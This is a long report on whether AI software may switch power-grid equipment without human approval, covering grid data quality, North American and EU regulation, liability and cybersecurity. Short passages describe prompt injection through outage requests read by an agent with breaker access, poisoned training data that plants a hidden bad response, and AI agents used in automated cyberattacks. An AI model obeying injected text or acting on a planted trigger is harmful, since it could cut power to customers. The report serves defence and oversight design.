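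Modelling neighbouring grids adds another source of error. Many North American companies have extended their models beyond their own borders to predict the effect of distant outages. According to NERC, these extensions were the main contributor to the ten failures of state estimation or contingency analysis in 2024, because they introduced inaccurate data, wrong connections and communication problems. NERC advises companies to tell their neighbours well in advance when they add or remove a substation. Software can predict more dangers with a larger model, but only if several organisations keep the model up to date.

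According to Kaveti, GE Vernova's solution is one model shared by all its applications. This would remove many mismatches, but a system operator that adopted it would depend more on one vendor, and a mistake in the model would reach every application at once. Disagreements between separate models sometimes reveal such mistakes.

### Connecting new software to an old control system

Energy management systems often stay in service for ten years or more, and many use interfaces that only their manufacturer fully understands. A new program may be able to read data from such a system but not send it commands. This hardly matters in advisory mode, since an operator can read the recommendation on one screen and enter the command on another. Closed-loop control requires someone to build and test the missing connection.

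The connection also has to be fast enough. Suppose contingency analysis runs every five minutes and a search for the best switching action takes another two. The data may be seven minutes old when the command goes out. If rising wind adds 20 MW a minute to a line, its flow will be 140 MW higher than the software assumed. These figures are invented, but they lie within the ranges that EPRI and NESO give for existing tools. The software can reduce the danger by checking the chosen action again against fresh measurements. A control-room operator works with equally old results, but can see the flow rising on the screen.

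Software also needs a rule for commands that receive no reply. If it sends a power plant a command to lower output by 50 MW, gets no reply and sends the command again, output falls by 100 MW if the plant received both. A command to set output to a fixed level, such as 350 MW, is safer because repeating it changes nothing. A human operator would probably telephone the plant, and so would not need a written rule.

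Any later change can break a working connection. NERC found that many maintenance failures occurred because staff had not updated settings to match changes in the grid. It recommends reviewing settings after a change to the model, the retirement of a power plant or a software upgrade. MRO counted four significant control-system failures in its region in 2025. They lasted 84 minutes on average, and all happened during or shortly after routine maintenance. So the riskiest time for a closed loop may be just after maintenance or an upgrade.

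Engineers can test each change by replaying a stored set of past situations and comparing the software's actions before and after the upgrade. They must then decide whether each different action is an error or an improvement, which takes time if there are hundreds of differences. AI makes such testing more frequent, because vendors may replace a language model several times a year while the energy management system around it stays the same. Khuhro reports that the Montreal panellists opposed continuously retraining a model on live grid data, because a system operator could then no longer reproduce or validate its behaviour.

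### Common formats and tool interfaces

The common information model (CIM) is an open standard for describing a power grid. It defines types of equipment, such as breakers and sections of line, and the information that belongs to each. Software from one company can therefore read a file from another company's software and identify which breaker connects a given line to a given busbar. Each item has its own identifier, so programs can determine whether two similar names refer to the same substation. European transmission system operators exchange grid models in a format based on this standard.

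A shared vocabulary reduces the work of translating between systems, but it does not ensure that the data are correct. If a file lists a broken contact as closed, every program will read the same wrong status. Companies also have to convert their old databases, and one may have recorded a line as a single item while another recorded it as three sections. Language models do not always follow the standard. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the Montreal panel that they invent types of equipment data and may write a database query in the wrong language. Anderson also warned that out-of-date data can lead an AI agent to give invalid answers and potentially contribute to cascading failures.

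Standard tool interfaces let an AI agent operate existing software. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. A program with such an interface gives the agent a list of tools it can call and the inputs each one needs. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, by two RTE researchers, describes 34 tools that give agents access to the company's grid simulator. For example, one tool loads a grid, and others change its connections or run a power flow.

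The RTE team soon ran into problems that the protocol does not solve:

- Most MCP servers treat every call as independent. An agent could open a line in one call and then test the original grid in the next. RTE's server therefore keeps a separate copy of the grid for each session and applies every later call to it.
- A contingency analysis can produce more results than a language model can take in. The server filters out less important limit violations and combines others, while keeping the full results available on request. If the filter is badly set, the agent may never ask for the one result that mattered.
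- A planning engineer needs to add lines and change the structure of the grid in a simulation, but a control-room operator should not have tools that do this. The team wants the list of tools to depend on the user's role, and suggests creating it afresh for each user.

In early tests, an agent carried out an N-1 analysis in several steps, including on models as large as RTE's real grid. The team has not yet measured how often it succeeds. The server can also write out the agent's steps as an ordinary program, which lets an engineer inspect and repeat the work. These tools are for grid studies, where an agent's mistakes can affect only the simulator. An interface to live breakers would also need the timing and repeat-command rules described above, which the protocol does not supply.

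### Problems for people and problems for software

Most bad data harms both human and automatic decisions, so the data is worth improving whether or not a system operator closes the loop. Integration problems affect automatic action much more than human action, because people routinely and informally work around them.

| Problem | Effect when a person decides | Effect when software acts alone |
|---|---|---|
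| One faulty meter and nothing to compare it with | Misleads, unless the operator remembers earlier flows or calls the substation | Misleads, unless developers have set limits on plausible values |
| Wrong breaker status | Misleads | Misleads, and can lead to several wrong actions in quick succession |
| Failed alarms | Severe, as in 2003 | Little, if the software reads SCADA directly |
| Different names or ratings in two models | Causes delay; staff often recognise a wrong name but may miss a wrong rating | Can send a command to the wrong equipment or exceed a limit |
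| No reply to a command | Causes delay while someone telephones | Can repeat an action that has already happened |
| Two servers in charge | Causes confusion | Can carry out the same action twice |

Human approval protects against bad data only if the operator has another source of information. An operator who checks an action against the same state estimate that produced it will usually agree with the software, even when the estimate is wrong. Checking raw meter readings or calling the substation helps, but either takes more time than the faster control functions allow.

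## Finding out what the law allows and who is responsible

Even if the software chooses well and its data are sound, a system operator has to find out whether the law lets the software act alone. A rule can forbid automatic action, require a person to take part, or only hold an organisation responsible for the result. Most rules for transmission grids are of the last kind. Hardly any forbid automatic action, and a few require it.

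### North American standards

NERC's reliability standards bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, more than 1,800 organisations. In April 2024, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC's filing to the US Department of Energy, listed economic dispatch, voltage control and restoration among the tasks that AI might improve. NERC called this view preliminary, but it is unlikely to have suggested these uses if its standards prohibited them.

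The table lists the requirements that matter most for a closed loop.

| Requirement | What it demands | Does a person have to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6, R1 | Act to keep the grid reliable | No |
| TOP-001-6, R12 | Correct violations of the most dangerous limits in time | No |
| TOP-001-6, R13 | Assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes | No |
| TOP-001-6, R14 | Start a prepared plan when a limit is exceeded | No |
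| TOP-001-6, R16 | Give control-room operators authority over planned outages of monitoring and control equipment | Yes |
| PER-003, R2 | Fill real-time operating positions with certified people | Yes, on shift, but not for each action |
| PER-005, R3 | Verify that staff can do their real-time tasks, and check again within six months if a task changes | Yes, but not for each action |
| PRC-006, R9 | Disconnect customers automatically when frequency falls too low | No, automation is compulsory |
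| PRC-012, R1–R3 | Have remedial action schemes reviewed and approved before use | Only in the review |

The limits in R12 are those whose violation could cause a wide-area collapse. Each has its own deadline for correcting a violation, which NERC's definition caps at 30 minutes. A control-room operator can often meet that deadline by telephone, so R12 does not require automation, but software that acts sooner also complies. To prove that it started its plan under R14, a company can show NERC the settings of automatically switched equipment, so evidently a person does not have to carry out every correction.

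Reliability coordinators, which oversee several transmission companies across a wide area, have much the same duties. NERC's 2015 filing *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* requires them to act "via direct actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". NERC guidance (2017) also applied the 30-minute assessment to them.

NERC's definition of an operating instruction does create a legal problem for automation, because it covers only commands by operating personnel. Under R3 of TOP-001-6, a power plant or local network company must obey such a command unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A message that software writes and sends by itself does not fit the definition, so the plant may have no duty under R3 to follow it. In the two-line example, a system operator could let software open the operator's own breakers but might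 need a separate agreement before software could order the city plant to raise its output. Market rules already fill this gap for ordinary dispatch by requiring plants to follow electronic targets.

Certification limits automation less than it may seem to. PER-003 specifies who may fill a real-time position but does not list commands that person must approve. An unstaffed control room would be hard to reconcile with PER-003 and R16, but one with certified staff and extensive closed-loop software would not be.

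### How a click changes the approval process

Under PRC-012, the owner of a new remedial action scheme sends the design to its reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner cannot put the scheme into service until every reviewing coordinator approves. Planners re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, and the owner must analyse each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days.

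NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme covers automatic reconfiguration of the grid, so software that opens lines to relieve overloads would probably count. A reviewer could study the software if it chose among a few dozen prepared arrangements. If it searched the 134 million arrangements of three large substations, nobody could list in advance what it might do, and the owner would have to ask for approval of the limits on its behaviour instead. PRC-012 does not rule this out, but it was written for fixed schemes.

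The definition excludes automatic sequences that a control-room operator starts by hand. A series of switching operations that would otherwise need PRC-012 review can therefore avoid it if a person starts the series with one click. This exclusion makes sense for a sequence that engineers wrote and tested beforehand, but when software has just generated the sequence, it gives the system operator a legal reason to keep requiring the click, whether or not the person adds any judgement.

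### What violations cost

US law allows penalties of more than $1.5 million a day for each violation, and NERC gives most of the TOP-001-6 requirements its highest risk rating. Actual settlements are usually much smaller than the maximum. After the 2011 blackout in the south-west, the owner of a badly coordinated automatic scheme settled for far less than a utility whose staff had planned badly. Southern California Edison, which owned the scheme at San Onofre, agreed to pay $650,000, while Imperial Irrigation District, a neighbouring utility that had not prepared for overloads on its own transformers, settled for $12 million, most of it in compulsory investment.

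### European rules for running the grid

European law goes further than North American law in requiring automation. The EU guideline on transmission system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, requires the automatic process that restores frequency to run in a "closed-loop manner". This process, set out in Article 145, is the European counterpart of automatic generation control. A separate EU regulation on emergencies requires that customers be disconnected automatically when frequency is low.

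For overloads, the guideline assigns responsibility but doesn't prescribe a method. Article 20 makes each transmission system operator (TSO) responsible for managing violations of its security limits and for designing, preparing and activating remedial actions. Article 21 requires it to choose the most effective and economically efficient actions, taking into account the risk that an action fails or that switching causes a short circuit. A TSO could cite the efficiency requirement to argue for automation if a faster response reduces the amount of redispatch it pays for.

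Article 37 covers special protection schemes, the European name for something close to a remedial action scheme. The TSO must assess in advance what would happen if the scheme malfunctioned, and coordinate its settings with the neighbours it could affect. Under Article 61, no one may work unsupervised in real-time operation until the TSO has trained and certified them. The TSO issues the certificate itself, whereas North American staff need one from NERC. None of these articles requires a person to approve each action.

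EU electricity law requires that national regulators be able to penalise a TSO by up to 10% of its annual turnover, though the guideline itself contains no fines.

### When grid software becomes high-risk AI

The AI Act adds a second set of rules, but only for software that counts as AI. It covers a switching policy learned in a simulator, but not systems that follow rules written entirely by people, such as a relay that disconnects customers at 49.0 Hz. Optimisation is harder to classify. Commission guidance from 2025 leaves out some mathematical optimisation, but the July 2026 amendments list "search and optimisation" among the AI types used to describe what testing bodies may assess.

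Annex III of the act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, which could affect state-owned TSOs.

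The exemption for older systems gives a TSO an incentive to install software before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. The exemption would suit a stable optimisation program better than a frequently updated language model, since regulators might treat a new model as a significant change.

A component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation is excluded, but under the amended act it still qualifies if its failure would create that danger.

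Software that automatically manages the two parallel lines to save money on redispatch is probably a safety component under the wording of the amended act, even if its vendor calls it an efficiency tool. If it left 200 MW of extra flow on the lines and then failed to act after a fault, the city could lose 1,400 MW, including the supply to traffic lights, lifts and home medical equipment. Software like Swissgrid's Optimizer probably would not be a safety component, because the secondary reserve corrects its mistakes.

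The Commission's draft guidance seems to draw the category more narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and one that only optimises performance or cost is excluded. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, which a national TSO very likely is. The draft appeared in May, two months before the amendments became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

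The draft's electricity examples, on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, depend heavily on what happens between the software's output and any harm:

- A tool that warns the control room of a coming outage is not high-risk. The control-room operator decides whether to switch anything, and a false warning does not cause an outage.
- A forecast of grid imbalances is not high-risk either, even though a bad one could affect grid stability, because the link to any harm is indirect.
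- Software that looks for anomalies in grid data appears on both lists. It is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or grid stability, and not high-risk when a person checks the anomalies.

The two anomaly examples are nearly impossible to tell apart, since a person who makes a critical decision with the software's help would normally check the anomaly too. They are also hard to reconcile with a general principle in the same draft. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, the principle is that human involvement alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk class. A TSO can't avoid the act just by adding an approval button, but connecting the warning tool directly to the breakers would remove the Commission's main reasons for exempting it.

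The provider of high-risk software for electricity assesses its own compliance, without needing a regulator's licence or an outside testing body. The provider needs a risk management process, technical documentation and automatic logs, and the TSO using the system has to appoint competent people to oversee it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a TSO with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is €150 million, less than a third of the €500 million possible under electricity law.

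### What human oversight means in Article 14

The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system in a control room while it is in use, but it does not require them to approve each action. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

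The same article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The legislators did not apply this rule to electricity, so Article 14 is compatible with a human on the loop.

Effective oversight is harder to define for an action too fast to override, such as opening a breaker. People would have to set the software's limits beforehand, watch how it behaves, and disable it or reverse its actions afterwards. That may be enough, since Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", but no court has confirmed this.

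The TSO would also have to plan how to stop in a safe state. If the two lines carry extra flow that depends on the software, the TSO would have to include a step in the stop procedure that returns the flow to 1,000 MW, or make sure control-room operators could do this quickly by hand.

Proving compliance could be the most expensive part. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A TSO would complete a checklist by showing that the screen has a stop button, but in an experiment it would have to show that control-room operators notice a wrong action and press the button in time. The cost of complying with Article 14 depends heavily on which kind of test regulators come to expect.

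### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies for it. The commission will compare those policies with common AI governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

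New York's commission has opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI but has not yet judged any utility's software, although Walton (2026) calls the inquiry an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Many forecasting programs would fit that definition, and some conventional control software might too. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

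The uses reported so far are a long way from closed-loop control of the transmission grid. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The inventories could still reveal software that acts alone, which would give regulators a list of such functions that few other places have. The order does not ban any of these functions.

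### Who answers when software cuts off a town

Suppose two lines supply a town. An approved automatic scheme opens one of them whenever a fault elsewhere would overload it, leaving the other to supply the town. Then such a fault occurs while the other line is out for maintenance and nobody has disarmed the scheme. The software opens the only line still in service, as designed, and the town loses 50 MW for two hours.

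In North America, the transmission company answers to the regional body that enforces NERC's standards. Investigators would ask whether the approved design allowed for maintenance on the other line. They would also check whether the control room was monitoring the scheme's status, as R10 of TOP-001-6 requires. The town's loss of power would not necessarily be a violation, because some approved schemes disconnect customers on purpose. The company would probably be at fault for taking the line out without disarming the scheme. The coordinator's earlier approval would show that others had reviewed the design, but would not excuse how the company used it. The vendor has no duties under NERC's standards unless it also owns, operates or uses the grid.

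In the EU, the TSO would answer to its national energy regulator, which would want to see the TSO's study of what happens when the scheme malfunctions. If the scheme were high-risk AI and the AI Act's duties for such systems had begun to apply, a second authority could question the TSO and the vendor under that Act. The vendor would have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, though a two-hour outage in one town probably would not qualify. A TSO that built the software itself would have the vendor's duties as well as its own.

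Britain had a larger case on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, two power stations lost output, the frequency fell, and automatic relays disconnected more than a million customers. The owners of the power stations, Hornsea One and Little Barford, each agreed to pay £4.5 million because their plants had not stayed connected. UK Power Networks, a local network company, paid £1.5 million because it had decided to start reconnecting customers before the system operator told it to. The energy regulator, Ofgem, found that the network companies had otherwise disconnected and reconnected customers as expected. The rules required the relays to disconnect customers, and no company paid a penalty for that.

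Many American utilities operate under terms that protect them from customers' claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence. In 1981, in a case brought by a grocery store, New York's highest court upheld a finding of gross negligence against Consolidated Edison over the 1977 New York City blackout. The control-room operator had failed to disconnect some customers in time to keep power on for the rest. Keeping a person in charge therefore does not remove the risk of claims, because a utility can face them when that person fails to act.

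In Europe, national law governs most claims for lost supply. For products sold from 9 December 2026, a new EU directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable when a defect causes injury or some types of damage to private property. The directive does not cover a factory's lost production, which is likely to be a large part of the cost of a blackout.

### What the vendor's contract changes

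A contract can determine what a system operator and its vendor pay each other, but the operator still owes its duties to the regulator. Software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability, often at the price paid, and exclude indirect losses such as the cost of a blackout to others. If a system operator paid €4 million for software and then faced €60 million in claims, a cap at the purchase price would leave it to cover at least €56 million. The vendor may also promise only that the software matches its specification, and in the town's case the software did match.

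Advisory mode further strengthens the vendor's position, because the vendor can argue that the customer's staff made the decision. A closed loop removes that argument, so a vendor is likely to ask for a higher price, a narrower operating envelope or a promise from the customer that trained staff will supervise the software. A system operator should check that its night shift is large enough to keep such a promise, because the vendor could use a breach as a defence if something goes wrong.

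The amended AI Act gives the system operator some help with evidence. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Without that access, investigators may not be able to determine why a model opened a line.

The control-room operator can also take more of the blame. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that if harm occurs, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. An operator who had twenty seconds to approve an action may later have to explain that decision. The organisation remains responsible to the regulator, but it can use the log to show who approved the action.

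### Whether regulation is the obstacle

The strongest evidence against blaming regulation is the automation that already runs lawfully, from load-shedding relays to automatic generation control.

Some people who work on grid software read the law more strictly. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, by two RTE authors, argues that power grids, as critical infrastructure, must comply with the AI Act and therefore need human oversight. It also calls for explicit human validation of critical actions. Article 14 requires oversight of high-risk systems, but not validation of every critical action. The software described in the paper runs grid studies, and much of that work may not be high-risk. This strict reading still matters, because engineers who believe that the law requires approval will build approval into their products.

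A better argument for blaming regulation is that regulators and coordinators approve automatic functions one at a time, after studying what each will do. This suits a scheme with three possible actions, but a vendor offering software that could manage the whole control room would need many separate approvals. In North America, it would also need new agreements with every power plant the software would command. The whole project would then be impractical even though the law permitted each step.

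Uncertainty about regulation also discourages operators from closing the loop, even though no rule prohibits it. A European TSO planning a closed loop today does not know whether the final guidance will treat its software as high-risk or how regulators will test oversight. It can wait for the answers and lawfully use the software in advisory mode in the meantime.

Penalties add to system operators' existing reasons for keeping human approval, since regulators are much more likely to investigate a blackout than wasted wind power. Hardly any rules ban closed-loop control, so repealing them would not change this. Regulators could do more by stating what evidence they would accept for a limited closed loop, and by agreeing beforehand how they would judge a system operator that supplied this evidence but still had a town lose power.

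## Securing software that can switch equipment

An attacker who compromises software that only gives advice can mislead a control-room operator, but if the software can also send commands, the attacker can open breakers and change the output of power plants. The software already has a model of the grid, the addresses of the equipment and permission to use it, which an outside attacker might need months to gather. Hostile commands would also come from the usual server in the usual format, so they would be hard to tell from ordinary ones.

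N-1 security gives only limited protection against an attacker, because it prepares the grid for one loss at a time and an attacker can cause two at once. In the earlier example, a prompt remedial action can keep the city supplied if an attacker opens one of the two parallel lines, but opening both cuts off all 1,400 MW.

### How attackers could mislead the software

An attacker who can't take over the software may still be able to influence what it does. Someone who altered the records or simulations used to train a model could teach it to respond badly to one pattern of flows and normally to everything else, so its average test score would still look good. Optimisation software has no training data, but an attacker could change a line's rating in the grid model it relies on.

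State estimation can miss false measurements that agree with one another, but an attacker would need access to several meters and good knowledge of the grid to produce them. Sending a few readings to the control room by a separate, better protected route makes such an attack much harder.

Intruders can also attack through a supplier, since one vendor's update may reach many control rooms. *CIP-010-4 R1* (Ferris, 2025) states that NERC's current rules require system operators to verify the source and integrity of certain new software if a method is available. This check can catch a file that someone altered in transit, but it would not catch one that an intruder altered inside the vendor's own network before the vendor signed it. Engineers can at least inspect the code of an ordinary program, but they cannot find a hidden behaviour by reading a model's billions of numbers.

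Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They receive both instructions and documents as text, so a sentence hidden in a document may work as an instruction. California's outage tool reads hundreds of requests a night, but human reviewers make the decisions. If an agent with access to breakers read the same requests, anyone able to submit a request might be able to use the agent to switch equipment.

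### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. Some control-room operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not regain control. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled communication equipment, so the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

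A year later, malicious software opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's demand. The program sent commands in the grid's own communication formats, so this time nobody had to move a cursor. Staff restored the supply manually in a little over an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to disable protection relays, so that re-energizing the equipment by hand would damage it. That part of the attack failed. Manual control shortened the outage, but if Slowik is right, the attackers had planned for operators to use it.

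Attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and two plants that supply both heat and electricity. At the farms, attackers disabled the equipment that let local network companies monitor and control the sites remotely, and in two cases they also disabled protection relays. The farms kept generating. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, says the grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped. Network companies in Poland typically require these sites to communicate through simple serial links, which made the attack less likely to spread to the companies' own control systems.

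At the larger plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software automatically blocked a program designed to destroy data. However, the first signs of intruders dated back to the spring.

The attack on the smaller plant became public only in August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached it from a wind farm, over a private mobile network that both sites used. They stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and locked the staff out with new passwords. The staff assumed that a maintenance contractor had made a mistake. They started resetting the controllers and loading backups at about 7:30, while the attackers remained in the network until after 10:00. Their work prevented serious harm, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

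The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the other attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July. It also quotes a minister saying they came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The minister's claim is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's account that the grid was never at risk and that the attack on the larger plant failed.

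None of these attacks took over AI that had permission to switch equipment, so they are only indirect evidence about closed-loop control. They do show that attackers have learned to send valid commands and that they target the relays and communication links that would otherwise limit the damage.

### Automated attacks in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned of "largely automated cyberattacks" that use AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The agents make decisions faster than people, quickly revise failed requests, and combine small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges. The FBI said the campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. That week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated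 AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims, so its warning does not show whether such an attack has reached grid controls or what limited the harm where attacks succeeded.

The FBI wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected computers, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. NERC suggested in 2024 that AI could automate security responses in much the same way. Isolating a healthy computer by mistake is more serious in a control room than in an office, because it can make the grid insecure if the lines are carrying extra flow that depends on the software. The containment plan therefore needs a step that brings the flow back down.

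### What NERC's cybersecurity standards demand

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the computers that run the North American grid. Six of the subjects they cover matter most for software that can switch equipment.

| Subject | In force | Approved next version | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | CIP-002-5.1a | CIP-002-8 | Identify systems that could harm the grid within 15 minutes and rate their impact |
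| People's access | CIP-004-7 | CIP-004-8 | Train and background-check people before giving them access |
| Network boundary | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 | Control every connection into the protected network |
| Change control | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | Authorise and check changes |
| Suppliers | CIP-013-2 | CIP-013-3 | Manage security risks when buying equipment and software |
| Internal monitoring | None | CIP-015-1, then CIP-015-2 | Look for unusual traffic inside the protected network |

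Most of the new versions come from FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), a March order that approved 11 revised standards. They will apply from 1 July 2028, the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026, although Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April. Companies can adopt them early, starting in late November 2026.

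Internal network monitoring starts on 1 October 2028 at certain control centres and two years later elsewhere, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. FERC has since approved a wider version that also covers firewalls, door-access systems and shared virtual servers, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. The reason for the extension also applies to AI servers. An attacker can compromise a system outside the boundary and then enter disguised as a trusted communication, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) explains.

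In March, FERC also approved new password and intrusion-detection rules for low-impact systems, the lowest class. Attackers entered the Polish network through small sites with weak passwords, so these rules address a proven weakness.

### Why AI fits these standards badly

Under the 15-minute test, a program can become subject to the CIP standards once it gains control of equipment. Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, by the grid security blogger Tom Alrich, argues that a language model advising an authorised person falls outside the standards because it cannot affect the grid within 15 minutes by itself. A model that could open a breaker would clearly fall inside them. A system operator that keeps human approval may therefore avoid a large compliance burden. Alrich's reading is convincing for advice about tomorrow's outages but weaker for a recommendation that someone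 approves in 20 seconds, since a bad one could do harm well within 15 minutes.

Alrich opposes changing CIP-004 to let AI agents hold the same access rights as trained and vetted staff. He argues that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it, and that the grid needs "100% certainty" that an agent will never invent an emergency. No person or relay offers that certainty either, but his point about auditing is a good one. A system operator can avoid part of the problem by treating AI as a component with fixed permissions instead of as a member of staff. Automatic generation control, for example, sends commands all day without an employee-style user account.

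Change control is a bigger problem for models that vendors update often. Under CIP-010-4, a company must record a baseline for each system, including its software versions, and authorise any departure from it. For high-impact systems, it must also test changes before using them and check for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days. If a vendor replaces its model without notice, the company can't authorise or test the change beforehand. *AI in the Control Room*, published by the training company HSI, notes that the standards were not written for AI that learns by itself or changes frequently.

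The next version of NERC's standard, *CIP-010-5*, is more flexible but may leave a gap. Part 1.1 requires authorisation for changes that alter how security controls behave. A new model might switch equipment quite differently without changing any password or firewall, so the requirement might not cover it. A system operator would be wise to authorise and test such a change even if the standard turns out not to require it.

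Cloud hosting fits the standards badly because they were written for equipment that a company could locate and fence off. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes this older approach as physical and device-based. If a model that controls breakers ran in a vendor's data centre, the system operator would have to account for the people who can reach those servers, the other customers' programs on them and the connection to the control room. The 2026 revisions make it easier to run several virtual computers on shared hardware, but they don't remove these difficulties. Running a fixed copy of the model on the system operator's own servers would avoid most of them, but updates would be slower.

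The revisions also let a company use an alternative safeguard when a system cannot meet a requirement, for example because it is sealed and has few settings. FERC worried that companies could excuse themselves without anyone knowing, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and require reports. A vendor's AI product could be such a system, so these criteria will affect how much a system operator has to demand from the vendor.

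### Government guidance on AI control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on closing the loop. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment. CISA wrote the guidance with eight other agencies, including the FBI and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It is voluntary and mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

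The agencies advise companies to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, but do not tell them to rule it out. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their table of typical uses puts predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business network, where they might work on exported data.

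The guidance gives two reasons for limiting active control by AI: it may be unsafe, and it may respond too slowly for the equipment. Slowness is a reasonable objection to a language model that takes minutes, but it doesn't justify requiring human approval, which is usually even slower. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In addition to human oversight, they ask companies to set safe operating bounds, record AI actions under a separate identity, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

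They also prefer systems that push data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Advisory software can work this way because a person carries the recommendation across. A closed loop needs an inward connection, however good the AI is, because its commands have to reach the equipment.

### Whether a person would stop a hostile command

A control-room operator would probably refuse a request to open both lines to a city, but smaller manipulations are harder to spot. A request to move 50 MW between two plants looks routine, and if the attacker has also falsified the measurements, the data on the operator's screen will appear to support it. The operator can telephone the substation to check, but an automated attack could send dozens of commands during the call.

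Approval also has to be impossible to bypass. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 controlled the operators' computers and could have clicked an approval button as easily as they opened the breakers. A separate device that authorises each command would be much safer, provided the breakers reject commands without its authorisation and attackers cannot reach the device.

In Ukraine and at the smaller Polish plant, people were most useful after the damage had begun, when they drove to substations, reset controllers and loaded backups. This supports keeping crews and control-room staff who can run the grid without the software more strongly than it supports having them approve every action while the software is working.

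### Limits that work without a person

A system operator can place an independent limit check, a small program that rejects any command outside the operating envelope, between the control software and the equipment. The program can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. It should run on separate hardware with its own measurements, and the control software must not be able to change the check's settings. If both programs share a server or an administrator's password, one intrusion may defeat both.

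The limits need to cover the combined effect of a series of commands as well as each command. If the check allows up to 50 MW per command and the software can send one every minute, it can move 1,000 MW in 20 minutes. A total cap of 200 MW that only a person can reset would prevent this. For switching, the equivalent is a limit on breaker operations per hour.

Even a total cap does not make every command safe. If the two lines carry 1,200 MW and hostile software moves 200 MW in the wrong direction, the flow rises to 1,400 MW without exceeding the cap. The check also has to calculate each command's effect on the flow and block any that would leave the lines beyond their permitted limit. It should block commands to open one line while the other is out of service.

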